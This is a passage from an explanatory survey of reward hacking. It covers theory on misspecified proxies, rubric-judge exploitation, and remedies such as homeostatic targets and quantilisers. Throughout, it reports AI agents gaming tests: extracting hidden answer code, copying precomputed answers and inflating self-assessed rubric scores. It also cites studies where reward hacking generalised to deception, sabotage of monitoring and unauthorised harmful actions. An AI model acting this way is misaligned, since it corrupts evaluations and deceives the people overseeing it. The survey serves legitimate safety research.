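A proxy can fail this way even if it correlates well with the true reward. The researchers measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell, but it was lower for trained policies than for early ones. A correlation describes only the behaviour in the runs used to measure it, so if no car has yet stopped on the ramp, those runs don't show what stopping would do.

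A sudden fall in true reward is hard to predict from smaller agents, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted network. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent.

### What later work adds

These experiments date from 2022, and the agents were far less capable than current language models. Researchers still use some of the tasks to test remedies, for example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

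*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) qualifies the link between capability and reward hacking. It trains two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems where they can earn reward either by solving the problem or by hacking. On medium and hard problems, both models solved problems properly for a time and then returned to hacking. On easier problems, Phi never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still did.

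The researchers then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. A model that is better at the intended task may therefore hack less, because it already earns plenty of reward from that task. The evidence comes from only two models, but it fits the Riverraid result, where better steering raised both rewards.

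### Why an omitted good can disappear

Pan and colleagues showed that true reward can fall when an agent optimises a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which it must. Their argument has four premises:

1. Several things matter to the designer, and more of each is better.
2. These things share resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
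3. The proxy omits at least one of them, and always rises with those it includes.
4. Optimisation continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the process converges, every good the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. As long as some of an omitted good remains, the agent can give up a little of it and use the resources to raise the proxy.

Suppose two goods, a and b, share a budget of 10, so that a + b = 10. The true value is ln a + ln b, and the proxy is a alone.

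| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |
| Approaches 10 | Approaches 0 | Falls without limit |

As a rises, the true value changes at a rate of 1/a − 1/b, which is positive until a reaches 5 and negative afterwards. At first, therefore, raising the proxy also raises the true value, and a designer who checked the results only at this stage would see both improve.

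The loss is unlimited because ln b falls without limit as b approaches zero. If the true value were √a + √b, it would fall only from 4.47 at the balanced point to 3.16 when b is gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on unlimited losses therefore requires that an omitted good can fall to a sufficiently bad level and that no amount of the other goods can make up for this. One way to satisfy the second condition is for each good to add less value per unit of resources as it becomes more plentiful. With logarithms, for example, when a is 9.9 and b is 0.1, a little more b is worth 99 times as much as the same amount of a.

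The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start. In the paper's calculations, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually led to a loss.

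The argument fails if the goods don't share resources. If a and b had separate budgets of 5, the agent could raise a to 5 without taking anything from b. It also fails if the proxy stops rising, for example because a has a target of 6. It still holds if the proxy has diminishing returns but never stops rising. For example, the proxy 1 − exp(−a) becomes very flat, but its maximum is still at a = 10. But going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.00008, so a real training run might well stop earlier, in which case the premise of continued optimisation fails.

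### When no proxy is completely safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a world with shared resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: when can an increase in proxy return never reduce the true return? They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

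where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the available policies include no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. To gain a proxy point, the robot has to clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the owner loses at most the 1 point for the kitchen, so the owner is no worse off.

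Wrong weights can be harmless in the same way. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Suppose that it can also choose at random, and that the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two rewards are now hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the attic policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one.

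Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies in any finite environment, this holds only if one reward is trivial (every policy gets the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. Small changes in the policy's probabilities can shift these counts in many directions. Unless the rewards are equivalent or one is trivial, some shift raises one return and lowers the other.

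*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) identifies exactly which rewards rank all policies the same way. A designer can preserve the ranking while multiplying a reward by a positive number, adding a potential-based bonus, or moving reward between the possible results of an action so that the action's average reward stays the same. Any other change alters the ranking of some policies. A slight error in the ratio of two weights therefore usually makes a reward hackable.

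Restricting the policies can help only if the restriction is severe. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within a given margin of the best return, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. With a finite set, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, though the designer still has to find it. Returns then differ by fixed steps, which can be large enough that a small error in the reward does not reverse their order, as with the robot that could not choose at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this result the missing condition that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on a single line.

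Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition, so hackability is a poor measure of how dangerous a proxy is. A proxy counts as hackable however small the loss of true reward, and even if training would never find the policies that cause the loss. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to inaccurate simulators, which can reverse the ranking of two policies even if the reward is correct. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. For simulators, even a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe approximation exists.

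### Means mistaken for ends

In chess, a designer can write the true reward exactly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Protecting the queen matters only because it helps the player win. In other tasks, designers often reward means like this as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible policy.

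The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step it can try to leave, and with a small probability ε it succeeds and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay indefinitely or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/98, so a round trip takes 100 steps on average. The proxy is correct except in the intermediate state, where it gives M/20, or 5 points, for being on the way to the goal.

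| Behaviour | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained well on this proxy stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy as a mixture:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

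The value of a state measures how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.021 is enough to keep the agent there. The paper proves that, for any fixed β above zero, the same failure occurs if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Such a mixture can arise when a network learns a reward from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips may choose the one that ends closer to the goal. The usual learning method assumes that people consider only the rewards within each clip, so it treats closeness to the goal as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and compare enough single steps, the learned reward is the value plus a constant.

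In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward for the game Montezuma's Revenge. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The same values would make an ideal shaping potential. The mixed proxy is harmful because it rewards the agent for every step it spends in a promising state, rather than only for reaching one.

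The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper reports no new training experiments. But the paper suggests that the danger is greatest when an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can linger in a useful state along the way. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A cured patient leaves and brings the therapist no further reward, while a patient who resists a compulsion for one minute can do so again at every session. In a heated room, by contrast, the agent can stay at 22 degrees and collect the full temperature reward at every step, so it has little to gain by stopping on the way.

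## Objectives without a target value

Much of what people want from AI systems, such as good advice or reliable software, has no setpoint, which makes the reward harder to write. Three questions show how far an objective is from having one:

- Can anyone measure whether the agent has succeeded?
- Is there a value at which more is no better?
- Can the designer list the side effects that matter?

An objective is open-ended if the answer to either of the first two questions is no. The answer to the question about side effects determines how much damage an agent can do while its reward keeps rising.

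| Objective | Measure of success | Value at which more is no better | List of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a room at 22 degrees | A thermometer | 22 degrees | Short: mainly energy and wear |
| Win a game of chess | The rules | A win | Empty, if the agent can only make legal moves |
| Fix a software bug | Tests, which cover some cases | All tests pass, but this is a limit on the tests only | Partial: other features, speed, security |
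| Be a helpful assistant | Opinions of people or other models | None that anyone can state in advance | Never complete |

The answers depend partly on what the agent can do. A chess program that can only move pieces cannot damage anything off the board, but an agent with access to the computer that runs the game has other ways to win. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites a Palisade Research study in which language models acting as chess agents showed behaviour resembling specification gaming.

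Helpfulness does badly on all three questions. Even the best length for an answer varies, from two sentences for someone with chest pain to perhaps two pages for a student. An answer can also be false, evasive, flattering or overconfident, and a designer who penalizes these four faults will still miss others.

### A bug fix and its tests

Suppose a shop's software charges the wrong tax on refunds. Its developers write five tests, each with a refund and the correct tax, and reward an agent for the share of tests that pass. The maximum reward is 1, which a program can earn either by calculating the tax properly or by recognising the five refunds and returning stored answers. The developers want the correct tax on every future refund, which five tests can't measure.

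The heated room has a similar weakness if its thermometer hangs above the radiator. A second thermometer elsewhere in the room exposes the fault, and the heating controller can't find or interfere with that thermometer. Hidden software tests would likewise expose the stored answers, but a coding agent works on a computer, where it may be able to find and read them.

Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on what people want from the result. One example is an audit by the coding company Cursor, described in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI. An auditing model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software. It judged that 63 per cent of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution rather than working one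 out. The software's owner might be content with a copied repair, but it would mislead someone using the benchmark to measure Claude's skill.

### How often current agents exploit their tests

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much such shortcuts can distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave the model a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it scored those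 attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone changes the estimate more than twentyfold. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which makes the interval very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats.

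Thaman's benchmark compares more models under one definition. He gave 13 models from four companies multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. A grader that the agents could not access recalculated the right answers, and a separate set of rules checked the record of each run for exploits, so a run could be both correct and exploitative. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention and copied the answers in two steps.

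Exploit rates ranged from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, and its exploit rate was 0.6 per cent. R1-Zero went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

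He also made the honest solutions harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The rate rose for all 13 models, from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3. This is consistent with the experiment in which two small models returned to hacking on problems that were hard for them. Stricter checks and less access to files cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in the share of tasks solved.

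Small differences between the 13 models mean little, because the reported rates don't match the sample size the paper describes. It describes ten instances of six steps for each family of tasks, so even one exploit in those 60 steps would be 1.7 per cent, but some of the rates for a single family are as low as 0.3 per cent.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) found exploits far more often, in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Across seven leading agents, 57.1 per cent of runs counted as reward hacking. A prompt that drew attention to valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, so misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation. Because the shortcuts were planted, the rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, where an easy exploit may not exist.

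It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero compares three studies, two of which found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, while the third found the opposite. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports on an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. According to Greenblatt, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

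### Bad rewards and bad generalisation

These evaluations did not supply the rewards that trained the models. An agent that exploits them learned the habit in training. The training reward may have reinforced cheating, or the reward may have been sound and the model may have learned the wrong behaviour from it. One way to tell these faults apart is to check how the training reward would score the unwanted behaviour.

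Earlier this year, a bad reward led several versions of ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI had used a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so the language model learned to mention them more.

Rogero also describes a 2018 study of networks that learned to detect pneumonia from chest scans. The networks learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This is better described as bad generalisation than as reward hacking, Rogero's term for it, because the training signal was the correct diagnosis and would have penalised the mistakes on new scans.

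Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, involves both faults. Researchers gave models knowledge of certain exploits, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where those exploits worked. The models learned to cheat, as the reward encouraged them to. According to Rogero, they also became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. The coding reward did not encourage any of this, so a bad reward does not by itself explain the wider misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

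The wider effect has proved hard to reproduce. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and coding problems that allowed three known exploits. The reward gave passing the tests a weight of 4 and using the right format a weight of 1. In one version, the prompt described the exploits. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. The control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled.

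All four models learned to cheat under most settings in the version with prompts, but only two did in the version with documents. Even the models that cheated varied a lot in how much they misbehaved in other ways. On a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one run of a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time, and one run of a 32-billion-parameter model did so 15 per cent of the time. For two of the four models, the documents alone raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so the reward can't account for the whole effect.

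A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower pattern. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model took harmful, unauthorised actions to get a better score, which it had never done before this training, but it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader. This behaviour is close to what the faulty rewards had reinforced, since every environment rewarded satisfying the grader. The researchers chose the environments for their weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how often normal training produces such a model.

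The reward doesn't fully determine what a model learns from cheating. Rogero reports that researchers have reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The same cheating gets the same reward with or without this instruction, but the model generalises differently.

In a deployed model, the cause may be impossible to identify. After Claude Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way during a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched the model's training but could not find a single root cause.

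### The case for written criteria

For an objective like helpfulness, developers can describe a good answer in words and have another language model, the judge, decide whether an answer fits the description. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces this idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic that used one fixed set of principles for all prompts. Newer methods use a rubric with separate criteria for each prompt.

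Rubrics are a serious answer to open-ended objectives because a judge can apply a criterion such as "avoids misinformation", which no formula could compute. People can also read a rubric and correct it before training, whereas a learned preference score comes without reasons. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites another problem with preference scores, a 2023 finding that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a better reward model.

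In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric-based rewards to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the best version scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms than a model whose judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7 per cent.

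In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. A weighted sum of separate verdicts performed worse overall, and the researchers describe its fixed weights as brittle. Using the same general list of criteria for every question also performed poorly, because the list left out what each question required.

A further experiment compared several sources of guidance for the judge. The models trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and the scores come from 1,000 others:

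| Guidance for the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 percentage points, and a rubric based on a reference answer adds 12. According to the paper, even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

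The main HealthBench gains may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the test. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence of real improvement, since each question has one correct answer.

### How models exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI like Gunjal and colleagues, tested how reliable this judge is as a source of reward. They trained a similar model on medical and scientific rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92 per cent of both.

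At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy in the judge's view. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was for criteria that the panel considered unmet. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the right claim.

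On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and later lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. A better judge therefore makes rubric training more effective, at least when the test also uses rubrics.

But when the panel judged the second medical model with the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, and when it judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

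The rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 per cent to correctness and things it should avoid. An answer with all the listed content and every listed fault therefore scores 0.90, while an answer with half the content and no faults scores 0.54. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, this imbalance arises because it is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Helpfulness fails the question about side effects for the same reason, and a more accurate judge would still miss faults that the criteria don't cover.

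This explanation is plausible, but it is untested because the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with more weight on faults. They also trained only one model per setting, and the verdict without a rubric still comes from three language models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also measures hacking by comparing a training judge with a stronger one, likewise warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

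The evidence that models can exploit a judge's biases is more direct. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave judges known biases and reliably reproduced reward hacking in models trained on the judges' scores.

A model can learn to tell the judge that it has done well. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between them.

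## Limiting what a wrong reward can do

Better judges and fuller rubrics make a reward more accurate, but some errors always remain. A designer can plan for these errors by limiting how far the agent pursues its reward. One proposal is to give the agent a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise.

### The case for targets

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) takes the idea of bounded objectives from biology. Through homeostasis, an organism keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. Eating too much harms an animal, so it has no reason to eat without limit. Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives similarly lower the stakes of optimisation, and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

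In the earlier example of two goods with a shared budget of 10, the true value was ln a + ln b, and an agent that maximised a drove b towards zero. If the reward is −|a − 6| instead, the agent stops at a = 6 and leaves b at 4. The true value is then 3.18, close to the maximum of 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem no longer applies, because it requires a proxy that always rises with a.

The designer doesn't need to know the ideal target, since any target from 2 to 8 loses at most 0.45. But a target of 12 is more than the budget allows, so the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser and drives b towards zero. The argument therefore holds only if the target is modest compared with the resources available. The agent must also leave alone whatever it doesn't need, know when it has reached the target, and have no easier way to produce the same sensor reading.

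### Where the argument fails

In the example, b ends at 4 only because the two goods have to add up to 10. If the agent can also waste resources, every value of b from 0 to 4 earns the same reward as long as a is 6. The agent then has no reason to either protect or destroy b, so any small advantage can determine which it does. Suppose a starts at 0 and normally rises by 1 per step, but rises by 2 if the agent ruins b. The slow route incurs penalties of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 21. The fast route incurs penalties of 6, 4 and 2, for a total of 12, so the agent ruins b to avoid the extra 9 points of penalty.

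Uncertainty can also turn a bounded reward into an open-ended one. Suppose the agent earns 1 point if a is really 6 and nothing otherwise, and it is 99 per cent sure that a is 6. Its expected reward equals the probability that a is 6, so it has a reason to keep checking until it is certain. If each unit of b spent on checks halves the remaining doubt, the expected reward rises from 0.99 to 0.995, then to 0.9975, and so on. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore spend all four units of b on checks.

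A small penalty on resource use fixes this example. At 0.002 points per unit, the agent stops after two checks, because a third would add only 0.00125 points. But the penalty has to include the resources that the agent uses, so the designer must again list what matters. The problem is also more serious for an agent that plans by calculating expected rewards than for one that learns from experience, since random variation in training can easily hide a gain of a thousandth of a point.

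An agent may also be able to keep a sensor reading on target without controlling what the sensor is meant to measure. In the heated room, with the lower energy weight, keeping the air at 22 degrees incurs an energy penalty of 0.8 points every quarter of an hour. A small lamp under the thermometer would produce the same reading with almost no penalty, while the occupants sat at 18 degrees. A target limits what the agent can gain from this trick, because no reading scores better than 22. If the reward rose with the temperature reading, a hotter lamp would always earn more reward. A controller that can only move a valve can't use the trick, because it can't switch on a lamp.

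Many aims have no sensible target. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for these, so that each extra unit of a good adds less reward than the last. This encourages an agent to balance the goods in its reward, but it doesn't protect a good that the designer left out.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Neuroscientists use targets to explain where an animal's rewards come from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its setpoints:

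D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of one quantity, such as water, and hᵢ* is its setpoint. The reward for an action is the drive before the action minus the drive after it. Like the progress reward for the EXL-50U tokamak, this reward favours the behaviour with the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

The exponents determine how needs interact. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. For example, with n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that lacks 3 units of food and 1 of water has a drive of √(81 + 1), or 9.06. Eating a unit of food reduces the drive to 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. Drinking a unit of water instead reduces it only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. If the animal were not hungry, the same drink would earn a reward of 1. The most urgent need therefore dominates the reward. Going past a setpoint increases the drive again, so excess earns a negative reward.

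In one simulation, agents with no prior knowledge started 30 units from the setpoint and could move one unit up or down at each trial. An untrained agent moves at random, so it rarely takes many steps in the same direction. Each time it moves outwards it is punished, which makes it less likely to repeat that move when it returns to the same point. None of 100,000 agents strayed more than 61 units from the setpoint in 1,500 trials, and on average they settled at it. This shows that an agent can learn to hold a target without first deviating far from it. But the simulation had only one quantity, so it could not show what happens to a good that the reward omits.

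The theory also includes a biological case of a faulty sensor. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste and smell before they have digested it. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. In an older experiment that they simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not a key that sent the same amount of water directly to the stomach. When other animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. The senses in the mouth determined what the animals worked for, but a separate measure of their internal state determined when they stopped.

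*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the framework with deep neural networks. Like the original work, it aims to explain behaviour, not to test whether targets make artificial agents safe.

### Language models with several targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep quantities in balance over long runs. The researchers ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current levels, its rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers. The researchers reported the reward for each aim separately and designed the tasks so that the desired behaviour also earned the most reward.

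| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one randomly changing level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude too much |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near 100 | Both models sometimes pushed one level far above its target |
| Two open-ended goods | Divide up to 10 units per step, with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one good |

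In the task with two targets, the model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. At every step, it lost 10 points per unit of deviation for any level more than 10 units from its target. GPT-4o mini handled one run well for 41 steps, then began to overconsume, and finished with the second level 227 units above its target. In another run, it consumed 325 units at step 99. This earned 325 points, but the level was almost 11,000 units above its target, for a penalty of about 110,000 points.

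The task with two open-ended goods produced a similar collapse. From step 11 of one run, Claude put all 10 units into the first good at every step and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned 0.9 points. In the second good, they would have earned 6.3 points and reduced an imbalance penalty that had reached 460 points per step. A hint in the prompt to balance the totals improved performance, but some runs still failed.

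Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on unlimited maximisation, or may copy the pattern of their own earlier replies. Copying fits the worst run well. GPT-4o mini's consumption went from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35, and much later from 310 to 315, 320 and 325, as if it were continuing a number series. But copying doesn't explain how such a pattern starts.

The published examples can't show how common these failures are, because the researchers chose them to illustrate types of failure and reported no overall rates. In a separate article, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide failures that begin at different steps and affect different goods. They add that some runs succeeded to the end, while those that went wrong usually did not recover. Counting the failed runs would have avoided the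 problem with averages.

The models in the experiment also only read the bounded rewards as text and weren't trained on them. The experiment shows that a model can understand a target and still overshoot it, but it doesn't test whether training on targets produces safer agents. Current models are far more capable than the two in the study, so they might do better.

### Quantilisers

A target limits how much of a quantity the agent seeks. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard it searches for a high reward. The designer starts with a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as an experienced worker. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the best share q, and picks from these at random in proportion to P:

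Q(x) = P(x)/q if x is in the best share q, and 0 otherwise

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the exact formula, which also covers ties at the threshold. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

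Suppose a worker would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The proxy scores them from 1 to 1,000, and only the plan with the top score causes hidden damage, which amounts to 1,000 points.

| Way of choosing | Average proxy score | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the worker (q = 1) | 500.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 10% | 100 |
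| Take the highest score | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

With q = 0.1, the quantiliser achieves most of the possible gain in proxy score, and its expected damage is a hundredth of the maximiser's. Its cap on each action's probability is stricter than a KL penalty, which limits change only on average. In the earlier example, a KL-penalised model could raise the frequency of an answer from once in 10,000 attempts to 69 per cent. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most once in 1,000.

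*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. This matters because if 10 per cent of the worker's plans involve cheating, and cheating scores highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 always cheats. The bound still holds, because it allows ten times the worker's rate of cheating, which is 100 per cent. There may be no suitable record for a job that nobody has done before.

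The bound also weakens if the agent quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then needs a base distribution over them.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts quantilisation to agents that may observe a false reward, but leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that optimising less strongly would be worth the loss of performance, which it expects to be significant because the restriction applies to all the agent's planning. The table shows that this loss need not be large, but it would be for a job that requires a plan far better than any in the worker's repertoire.

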